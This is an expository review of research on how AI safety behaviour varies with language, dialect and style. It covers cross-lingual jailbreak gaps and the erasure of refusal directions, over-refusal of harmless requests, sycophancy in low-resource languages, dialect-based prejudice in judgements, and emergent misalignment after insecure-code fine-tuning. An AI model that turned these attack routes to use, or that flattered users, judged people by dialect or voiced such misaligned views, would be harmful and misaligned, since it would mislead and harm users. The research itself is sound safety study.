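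Separate classifiers that screen for dangerous content now block some harmless requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's classifiers a wide safety margin because of the model's cyber capabilities, and expects them to keep blocking some harmless uses. In August 2026, the company revised the written rules for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the new version blocks far fewer harmless biology requests than the one at Fable 5's launch. A wide safety margin will block some harmless requests even if the classifier responds only to their meaning, so these blocks don't necessarily involve entanglement.

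## Refusals that weaken in other languages

Translating a request changes its words, its grammar and often its script, but should leave the harm as it was. Many models nevertheless refuse harmful requests less reliably in other languages than in English. The cross-lingual safety gap is the difference between a model's rate of unsafe answers in one language and in another, usually English. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, calculate it from attack success rates (ASR):

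```
gap = ASR in the language − ASR in English
```

A model that gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in English and 35% in Swahili has a gap of 25 percentage points. A negative gap means fewer harmful answers in the other language, but this may only be because the model can't follow the requests well enough to help with them.

### How large the gap is

Early chat models refused harmful requests far less reliably in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of such languages. In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that harmful requests in these languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for widely used languages. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely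 to produce harmful content as prompts in widely used ones.

Small open models still refuse harmful requests far less often in some languages than in others. *Minionese* tested three of them on 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of the requests on average in English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French, but 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. Qwen2.5 7B failed to refuse 96% in Swahili. *LSR* (2026) found that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages, although it tested only one model, on a small dataset with automated scoring.

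Stronger commercial models vary much less across languages, at least when the requests are plain. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models on 200 such requests in ten languages. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 3% to 8% of them, depending on the language, while Llama 3.1 8B's rate ranged from 6% in English to 54% in Bengali. Claude Sonnet 4's rate ranged from 1.5% to 6%, and English was one of its two worst languages.

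*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between English and Korean in newer models. When given plain requests about national security and public safety, five commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4, complied 6 points more often. But Korean has far more digital text than Yoruba, so these figures don't show how the same commercial models would behave in Yoruba.

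### Three possible causes

A model might be less safe in another language because it understands the language poorly, because its training contained few safety examples in that language, or because it learned to associate refusal with English. A simplified formula shows how these causes differ:

```
P(refuse) = σ( w·H + b·E − t )
```

H is how strongly the model registers the harm in a request, and w is how strongly registered harm pushes it towards refusing in the language of the request. E is 1 for English and 0 for any other language, b is the push towards refusing that comes from English itself, and t is a threshold.

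Poor comprehension makes H small. Many of the model's replies to harmful requests should then be useless rather than harmful.

When a language has few safety examples, w is small, so the model will probably understand a harmful request in that language but answer it anyway. Adding safety examples in that language should close the gap there, but may not help in unrelated languages.

If refusal has become attached to English, b is positive. The model should then refuse less often in other languages, even ones it knows well. It should also refuse harmless requests more often in English than in other languages, because English makes refusal more likely for those requests too. Adding safety examples in a few other languages should make English a worse predictor of refusal, and so strengthen refusals even in languages with no safety examples.

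Only an attachment to English is entanglement, because in that case the language itself acts as a cue. But the causes can combine. If the safety examples are mostly in English, they could produce both a small w in other languages and a positive b.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

A study has to measure poor comprehension to separate it from the other causes. Anyanwu and colleagues measured it with 400 harmful requests covering hate speech, dangerous instructions, political manipulation and stereotypes. More than half of the requests were newly written about Nigerian situations. A Yoruba linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated the requests into Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English.

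Two native speakers per language judged whether each reply was harmful and, separately, whether it showed that the model had understood the request. The rates below come from about 120 replies per model in each language, so one percentage point is roughly one reply.

| Model | Harmful replies: English | Yoruba | Pidgin | Requests understood: English | Yoruba | Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
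| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 68% | 28% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 50% | 72% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 74% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 82% | 8% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 99% | 8% | 87% |

Aya 101's rate of harmful replies is 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English because it understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests, and it refused none of them. As a share of the requests it understood, its harmful replies were 88% in English and 89% in Yoruba. Qwen3's 1% rate of harmful replies in Yoruba likewise reflects its failure to understand 92% of the requests.

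This division is only a rough correction, because a reply can be harmful without showing that the model understood the request. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 11% of the Yoruba requests but understood only 8%. It sometimes just repeated the request, and repeating a hateful request may have counted as harmful.

GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and its harmful replies rose from 18% to 41%. Poor comprehension can't explain these results, because the model understood at least 72% of the Yoruba requests. Its comprehension score was lower in English than in Yoruba, likely in part because it refused far more often in English, and a short stock refusal doesn't show whether the model understood the request.

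Qwen3 gave more than twice as many harmful replies in Pidgin as in English, even though it understood somewhat fewer of the requests, which should have reduced harmful replies if anything. Its refusals fell only from 34% to 27%, so most of the increase must come from requests that it neither refused nor answered harmfully in English. The language may therefore affect how carefully a model answers as well as whether it refuses.

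The gap in Pidgin also depended on the kind of request. Overall, the six models refused 52% of requests for dangerous instructions and gave harmful replies to 27%, in both English and Pidgin. The average gap must therefore come from requests involving hate speech, political manipulation and stereotypes, where harm that depends on local culture may be harder to recognise. A gap is not inevitable, since Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly everything and gave no more harmful replies in Yoruba or Pidgin than in English.

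These results make some of the highest published rates look doubtful. For Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, *Minionese* reports an attack success rate of 100%, and *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests. Anyanwu and colleagues found that it gave harmful replies to only 11%. The studies used different requests and also defined failure differently. *Minionese* counted any coherent reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. Its coherence filter checked only features such as length, language and valid characters, so a reply that repeated a Yoruba request word for word could pass.

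### Refusal directions across languages

Wang and colleagues tested whether models have a separate refusal mechanism for each language, or none outside English, as they might if refusal were tied closely to English. They computed refusal directions from harmful and harmless requests in several languages. When they erased the English direction, models largely stopped refusing in the other languages too. Erasing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance approaching or exceeding 90% in nearly all cases. Adding a direction reduced compliance to near zero in most languages.

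These models seem to use much the same refusal mechanism in many languages, but a harmful request won't necessarily activate it in each one. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 25% in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean, even though it has a shared refusal direction across those languages.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to how clearly a model separates harmful from harmless requests. They measured this with the silhouette score, which for each request is

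```
s = (b − a) / max(a, b)
```

where a is now the average distance from its activations to those of other requests in its own group, and b is the average distance to the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese.

However, Llama's silhouette score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, although the model complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score without making them easy to tell from harmless ones. If so, the score is a poor measure of whether a model can recognise harm.

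In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Silhouette scores were a better guide here, falling from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and 0.07 or less in Bashkir and Tajik.

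When a model already complies with 92% of requests, erasing a refusal direction can't raise that figure much. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room each direction used up:

```
effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)
```

The English direction had an effect of at least 0.8 in all four languages. The Belarusian direction also worked well in most of them, but the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't reliably control refusal in any language.

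That conclusion seems too strong for Tajik. Erasing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, an effect of 0.63, and in English from 4.9% to 33.2%, an effect of 0.30. The Tajik direction evidently contains some of the shared refusal signal, perhaps mixed with a lot of noise. Ivanova also took all the directions from the same layer, but the Bashkir signal most resembled the English one several layers later.

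Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse many requests in these languages once something activates its refusal mechanism. The experiment can't show whether the requests failed to activate it because the model didn't understand them or because it had too few safety examples. Ivanova tested one model on machine-translated requests, and she checked the translations by relying on related languages rather than native fluency.

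### Where recognition and refusal separate

*Minionese* also trained probes, separately for each language, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' activations. A probe's score is how often it ranks a random harmful request as more harmful than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. The probes scored at least 85% from the early layers onwards in the 13 better-resourced languages, including some in which the models often failed to refuse, such as Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu, the scores fell close to 50% in the late layers.

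This suggests that the main cause differs between languages. A model can often represent a request as harmful without refusing it in languages with a moderate amount of training text, but it may not represent the harm clearly in those with the least. However, the harmful and harmless requests in each pair differed in their key words, so a probe could succeed partly by recognising those words.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, followed a request through Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and major Indian languages. They used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They proceeded in three steps:

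1. They trained a probe to identify the language of a request. It was 99.6% accurate in an early layer, only 40% accurate in the middle of the network and 96% accurate at the end. The model seems to set aside much of the information about language and later bring it back.
2. They computed a harm direction for each language in those middle layers. The English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 to the Indian ones, which had a similarity of about 0.95 to each other.
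3. They compared the harm direction with the change in activations that accompanies a refusal. The two were nearly perpendicular in every layer, and the refusal change grew much larger towards the end of the network.

The languages also diverge at the end of the network. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. In the middle layers, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language, but in the last layer at most two were. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap comes from how the model produces a refusal, not from a failure to detect harm.

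But their results are also consistent with weaker detection. The harm direction was about one and a half times as long in English as in the Indian languages, so the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests differed more in English. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm signal by adding the harm direction at every step of the model's reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same strength produced refusals in about 13% of cases.

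In the formula above, the model's H and w may both be smaller in Indian languages. When Sarvam-30B replies in these languages, it reasons mostly in Latin letters, apparently in English, but still answers some of the harmful requests. This suggests that English text alone isn't enough to trigger refusal.

A partial check on a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, found a similar loss of shared experts in the late layers. The model complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. Because it wasn't a reasoning model, the check couldn't cover how the decision develops during reasoning.

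### When English is the weaker language

Models often answer plain requests most safely in English, but this is not always true of adversarial requests, whose wording disguises the aim or pressures the model to comply. Atil and colleagues ranked ten languages by how safe the models' answers were, averaged over the models they tested. English was the safest for plain requests but the least safe for one of the two types of adversarial request. Telugu was among the least safe for plain requests but the safest for both adversarial types. With the more effective type, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were unsafe rose from 6% to 94.5% in English, but only from 50% to 60% in Telugu.

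Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at interpreting unusual wording in languages they know well. A model that can't follow an elaborate request in Telugu is less likely to give a harmful answer. The study also didn't count replies as unsafe if the judge called them invalid, which could make models look safer in languages they know less well.

The reversal holds on average, but not for the two commercial models. For adversarial requests of the same type, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 15% in English and 82% in Bengali, while Sonnet 4 gave them to none in English and 47.5% in Swahili. A low rate for plain requests in a language therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate for adversarial ones.

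Lee and colleagues also found that adversarial requests were more effective in English than in Korean. Their harm score runs from 0 to 100 and gives more weight to more dangerous information. It averaged about 10 points lower in Korean and was lower for 12 of 14 models. People had refined many of these requests by testing them on mostly American models, so translation may have spoiled wording that worked in English. That would explain why the open models were safer in Korean with adversarial requests but less safe with plain ones.

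The commercial models were also safer in Korean with plain requests, which is the opposite of what an attachment to English predicts. Lee and colleagues suggest that Korean acts as a warning sign for these models. Some of the models they tested refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English, which supports the idea that the models become more cautious in general.

If training caused this shift, it would still be a form of entanglement, since writing in Korean doesn't make a request more dangerous. But the shift could also come from uncertainty about a less familiar language.

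### Safety training in more languages

The most direct remedy is to include more languages in safety training. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that when Qwen3 8B was trained only on widely used languages, attacks still succeeded 23.39% of the time on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests. Adding less widely used languages made the safety behaviour transfer more reliably. The method targets the parts of the model that languages share, and it kept over-refusal close to the original model's level.

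Either scarce examples or an attachment to English could explain that result. Testing whether the training helps in languages it leaves out would better separate the two explanations. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one encouraging case, CultureGuard, which trained a separate safety classifier on 386,000 examples in nine languages and found that it also worked in other languages. But the classifier only labels text, so it has no refusal habit to attach to English. The result is therefore better evidence that recognition of harm is shared across languages than that refusal is.

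The quality of training examples can matter more than their number. In another study in the review, Paul and colleagues translated preference data into Hindi and removed poor translations. Training on 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. Zhang and colleagues trained multilingual models to imitate refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. When they didn't filter out ambiguous refusals, attack success rates rose by up to 16.6 points.

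Translation also loses local meaning. LionGuard 2, a content filter for Singapore, became less accurate when its developers added training data that had simply been translated. But Bell and colleagues found that translating text into English before classifying it detected toxicity better than a multilingual classifier did in most low-resource languages. Translation may therefore be more useful for putting requests into a language the model handles well than for producing training examples in one it handles poorly.

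Adding a language can also weaken existing safety training. Upadhayay and Behzadan found that fine-tuning a model on a new language reduced its safety even when all the examples were harmless. A developer who adapts a model to Hausa, say, would need to repeat the safety tests in English as well as in Hausa.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had an attack success rate close to zero but also refused many harmless requests in every language tested. A multilingual safety test therefore needs to pair harmful requests with matched harmless ones in each language, and check that the model understood both.

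## Moral judgements that change with language and dialect

Language models also judge whether an act was wrong, whether a user's opinion deserves agreement, and what sort of person wrote a message. Like refusals, these judgements can change even when the content stays the same.

### The same dilemma in six languages

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, asked open models to judge moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The 2026 version of their study covers 13 models with 2 billion to 70 billion weights, and four collections of dilemmas. The verdicts in MoralExceptQA and ETHICS come from English-language sources, and those in CMoralEval come from Chinese annotators. The team translated these three collections into the other languages with a translation model. The fourth, UniMoral, contains dilemmas and verdicts that its creators collected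 separately in each language.

In one example, a person stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. A model judged this explanation reasonable in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic it rejected the explanation on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively, and in Hindi it gave no usable answer.

On the dilemmas from English sources, the models' verdicts in English differed from their verdicts in Spanish on 18% of items, in Russian on 20% and in Chinese on 21%. As with refusals, some of this disagreement could be due to chance.

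UniMoral is a better test of whether models adopt local norms, because it compares their verdicts in each language with those of people who speak it. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement and random guessing would score about 0.5, the models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. They agreed most with English speakers, so the changes in their verdicts between languages don't seem to bring them closer to local opinion.

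The Hindi score is too low to reflect a different moral outlook. To score that low, a model would have to do worse than guessing, perhaps by giving unusable answers or the same answer every time. The English dilemmas may also have been easier, since each language had its own set. The Chinese collection is inconclusive, because the highest average score was 0.51, in Russian.

Farid and colleagues also checked whether the moral values of UniMoral's human annotators, measured by questionnaire, predicted the models' choices. Concern for care did not predict the choices in any of the six languages, and no value predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. The test used only 194 dilemmas per language, so it could have missed weak links. The models' explanations varied less across languages than their verdicts did. Explanations from the best-performing model, Qwen3.5 27B, were mostly based on consequences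 in every language except Hindi, where duty was the most common basis.

### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

A verdict could change because a model reads the story differently or because it reasons differently about the same story. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the two by giving models English and Chinese stories and telling them to reason in either language. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 adapted from CMoralEval. Let Y(story, reasoning) be the share of verdicts that condemn the narrator, with E for English and C for Chinese. The effect of the reasoning language is then:

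```
effect = ½ · ( |Y(E,C) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(C,E)| )
```

Across nine models, changing the reasoning language shifted judgements on the Reddit dilemmas by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for changing the story's language. Most models became more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese.

These averages hide many changes in individual verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4's overall harshness moved by less than 3 points when either language changed, yet up to 19% of its verdicts flipped, so most of the flips must have cancelled out. Changing the story's language flipped about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language, and more in some models. The reasoning language seems to affect average harshness more because the flips it causes tend to go in the same direction.

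Li and colleagues conclude that models apply much the same moral priorities in Chinese as in English, but more leniently. They estimated how strongly six moral considerations, such as loyalty and harm, predicted each model's verdicts. The ranking of these considerations barely changed between languages, with an average correlation of 0.88. A model's values can still appear to change in individual cases. In one case, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English, emphasising equality, but supported them in Chinese, emphasising loyalty.

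The models' Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, and verdicts tended to be more lenient when the reasoning was shorter, so the leniency in Chinese may not come from Chinese norms at all. Telling a model to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the leniency without removing it.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy also varies with language. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models in 38 languages on 33 topics, from technology to illegal activities. They gave each model a user's opinion and two fixed replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing or refusing. The models didn't write anything. Instead, the researchers calculated which reply each model found more probable, using the average over the reply's N tokens:

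```
S(reply) = (1/N) · Σ log p(token)
```

The table shows how often the agreeing reply scored higher. The last column covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from post-training data.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 nearly absent languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
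| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The increase was about as large for dangerous opinions as for harmless ones. In Qwen, for example, the gap between the first and last columns was 19.8 points on safety-critical topics and 18.2 on neutral ones. Several models preferred to agree with harmful premises more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

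However, a model that understood nothing would have no reason to prefer either reply, so its rate would tend towards 50%. Most of the averages in the last column are near that level, which may mean that the models had lost the ability to tell the replies apart rather than become more inclined to agree with the user. Rates above 70% need another explanation, which could be that the agreeing replies were more probable as text. The test doesn't correct for how probable each reply would be without the user's opinion.

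Shah and colleagues attribute the increase partly to tokenisation, because agreement was more common in languages whose words the models' tokenisers split into many tokens. This is a correlation, although they call it causal evidence, and those languages also tend to have less training data. Splitting words into more tokens can also affect S directly. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, shows that a low-resource language need not have a higher rate if training covers it well.

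### Judging a speaker by dialect

Dialect can affect a model's judgement about a person even when the model understands the text. Sociolinguists study such prejudice in people with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners judge speakers who use different dialects or languages. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted it for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used tweets in African American English and standard American English, none of which mentioned race. Some were pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

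The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a statement by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. In hypothetical cases where the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't explain the prejudice.

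Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on 260 sentences, each in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models assessed the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective, such as "reliable" or "lazy", Abdullah and Orji computed

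```
q = S(adjective | dialect) − S(adjective | standard American English)
```

where S is again an average log-probability per token. For Pidgin-speaking tenants, q averaged 0.18 on negative adjectives, which makes those adjectives about 20% more probable. African American English and Pidgin both attracted more negative adjectives overall, while Nigerian Standard English attracted fewer than standard American English did.

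These effects are small. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect differences with trivial ones, such as whether a person liked red or blue, the scores changed almost as much. Pidgin also raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet" for a roommate, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. The evidence for prejudice is stronger where a negative word becomes more probable but its opposite does not, and where most models show the same pattern. African American English made negative adjectives more probable for neighbours in nine of the ten models and for roommates in all ten.

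Pidgin raised the adjective "foreign" most for neighbours. Pidgin is reasonable evidence that a speaker comes from West Africa, so a model could make that inference without prejudice. Pidgin also sharply raised "corrupt", though it is no evidence that a tenant is corrupt.

Testing one text at a time may also understate the problem. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) found more bias when a model compared tweets in the two American dialects directly, and more still when the prompt named the dialects.

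### Emotional wording

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had GPT-5.1 add an emotion to first-person descriptions of an act. For instance, a narrator who bought a puppy from a breeder instead of a shelter was now described as "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse" while doing so. Seven models then rated how acceptable each act was, from 1 to 7.

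Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. On 4,678 situations that people tend to disagree about, Qwen3 8B's ratings rose by 1.21 points on average with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. GPT-5.1's and Gemini 3 Flash's ratings changed much less, and human ratings did not shift systematically in this way.

An emotion is more than a matter of style, though. Remorse made acts more acceptable to the models despite being a negative emotion, and we might reasonably think better of someone who regrets what they did. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that psychologists have found emotional salience and personal relationships affect people's moral judgements too.

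In a second test, Saim and Jiang added the same emotions to reasonable and unreasonable versions of a claim, such as expecting a boyfriend to buy dinner because it is an anniversary (reasonable) or because the narrator cheated on him (unreasonable). In up to 20% of cases, the emotion led a model to rate the unreasonable version above the reasonable one, a result that is harder to dismiss than the first test's. Because both tests used explicitly named emotions, they don't show how politeness or formality would affect a verdict.

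### Should a verdict depend on language?

One view is that language is evidence of culture, and that cultural norms help determine what counts as wrong. Whether an adult son insults his parents by refusing their money depends partly on what families like theirs expect. Someone who writes about a dilemma in Hindi probably comes from a family with different expectations than the average Reddit user's, so a model that ignores the difference imposes one culture's norms on everyone. Models may be prone to this mistake. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models, some as old as GPT-2, underestimated how much moral views differ between countries, compared with survey results.

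The opposing view is that translation doesn't change what anyone did. The parents who demand a paternity test are the same people in the Chinese version of the story, with the same expectations of one another. Language is also a poor guide to culture, since people speak Spanish in both Madrid and Lima, and a bilingual user could ask the same question in either language. Farid and colleagues also decline to treat language as a direct proxy for culture.

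The disagreement is largely about whose norms should count. A translated story should get the same verdict if the norms of the people in the story count, but the verdict could reasonably change with the user's language if the user's norms count instead.

On the cultural view, differences are acceptable if they match the judgements of local speakers. Qwen's emphasis on duty in Hindi may be an example, because Farid and colleagues consider it broadly consistent with research on South Asian norms. But this view can't justify most of the differences in their study, because the models agreed less with local speakers in other languages than in English. Someone who thinks the same act deserves the same judgement can still accept explanations that stress loyalty in one language and equality in another, as long as the verdict is the same.

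On either view, a model's verdict shouldn't change only because it reasons in a different language, since the story and the user are the same. Nor should a model agree more with dangerous premises in Khmer, or sentence speakers of a particular dialect to death more often. Li and colleagues point out that bilingual people also tend to judge more leniently in a foreign language. The models' leniency may resemble this human habit, which might explain it but doesn't justify it. A user can avoid part of the problem by saying where the people in a dilemma live, so the model doesn't have to guess their culture from the language.

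### Pretraining text or fine-tuning?

The evidence suggests that prejudice against dialect comes mainly from pretraining. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had additional training with human feedback from OpenAI. GPT-3.5 described African Americans much more favourably when a prompt named them, but its prejudice against African American English was not significantly different from GPT-3's. They suggest that models learn this prejudice from web text, which includes parodies of the dialect, and that feedback data contains no examples that teach models to treat it and Standard American English equally. The comparison covers only two models, which may differ in other ways.

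Preference training may add to the problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers. When the prompts and answers were converted to African American English, the models' accuracy in picking the better answer fell by 4 percentage points on average. Given a request for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a PIN when the text was in standard English, but reversed that ranking when the text was in African American English.

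The reward models also gave the converted texts lower scores, but on texts written by people, nine of the 17 models significantly favoured African American English and six favoured standard English. Part of the apparent bias may therefore come from unnatural conversions.

Further training can change how a model treats dialect, wherever the prejudice came from. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned models to treat equivalent tweets alike. This reduced the bias for some traits when the models saw one tweet at a time, but did so less consistently when they compared tweets side by side.

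The source of moral verdicts across languages is less clear. Farid and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 32B for phrases that also appeared in its answers. For English answers, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. But pretraining data is so much larger that most matches would probably come from it anyway, and only about 3% of the words in the answers matched. Farid and colleagues caution that a match doesn't show that a document caused a verdict.

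The sycophancy results can't separate the two stages either, because Shah and colleagues tested only finished assistants. The models may already have favoured agreement in some languages before post-training began.

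## Changes of character caused by tone, taste and old-fashioned words

Most of the evidence so far concerns the style of the input, but the style of the replies a model learns to write can matter too. Fine-tuning a model to answer in an unusual manner can change its persona, even in conversations unrelated to the training examples. Research on this began with training data that was harmful in only one narrow way.

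### Training on insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code, and the reply was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But it also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a killer.

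To measure this, the researchers asked each model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how well it fitted human values. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence but below 30 for values. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad or odd examples.

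Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with three kinds of control:

- models fine-tuned on secure code;
- models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests;
- models fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user asks for it, for example to teach a class.

None of the controls became misaligned in a similar way. The teaching control is the most informative because its replies contained the same flawed code. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent behind the replies matters as well as their content. Slipping a flaw into a customer's program seems malicious, but supplying a flawed program for a lesson does not. However, later work shows that changes of this kind can hide misbehaviour that returns when a prompt resembles the training data.

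Emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusals. Models trained to comply with harmful requests answered those requests but rarely produced harmful content unprompted. The insecure-code models gave malicious answers to innocent questions, even though they usually still refused harmful requests. A safety test that only measures refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

Emergent misalignment doesn't depend on post-training. A Qwen base model fine-tuned on insecure code also gave misaligned answers at a high rate. Because the model answered every question with code, the team put the test questions inside a small web program. Some answers were hard to classify as either bad code or bad values.

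Researchers disagree about how easily a developer could avoid the problem. Betley and colleagues found that a Qwen coding model kept becoming more misaligned while it was still improving at the coding task, so they doubt that stopping training early would be enough. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models mastered the task before they became misaligned. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance.

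Training data can also cause misalignment without containing anything openly harmful. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then left that instruction out of the training data. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. A model fine-tuned on them gave misaligned answers, especially when a question had the same layout as the training examples. Sequences GPT-4o wrote without the instruction, or when told to be helpful, had almost no such effect. This data was still produced by a malicious instruction, unlike the data in the experiments with swearing, tastes and bird names.

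### Factual answers with swear words

In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, Hunter (2025) tested whether a change of writing style alone could affect a model's values. Llama 3.1 8B wrote answers about random Wikipedia topics, and another model was told to rewrite them with frequent swearing while keeping them factual and helpful. Two models then checked the rewrites and rejected any that insulted the reader, added speculation or disparaged a people or place, which left about 2,000. Hunter fine-tuned one copy of the Llama assistant on the rewrites and another on the original answers, then asked both copies the questions from the insecure-code study.

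In a trial of 200 answers, the judge model gave low scores to answers that were full of swearing but, in Hunter's view, harmless. For example, it gave 10 out of 100 to a crude, enthusiastic account of the Svalbard seed vault, which the tested model had offered to a bored user. Hunter switched to a different judge and told it to ignore profanity if the underlying message was helpful. The bias shrank but remained, particularly against gruff or sassy answers. An automatic misalignment rate for the tested model would therefore partly measure its tone, which the experiment was meant to separate from its values.

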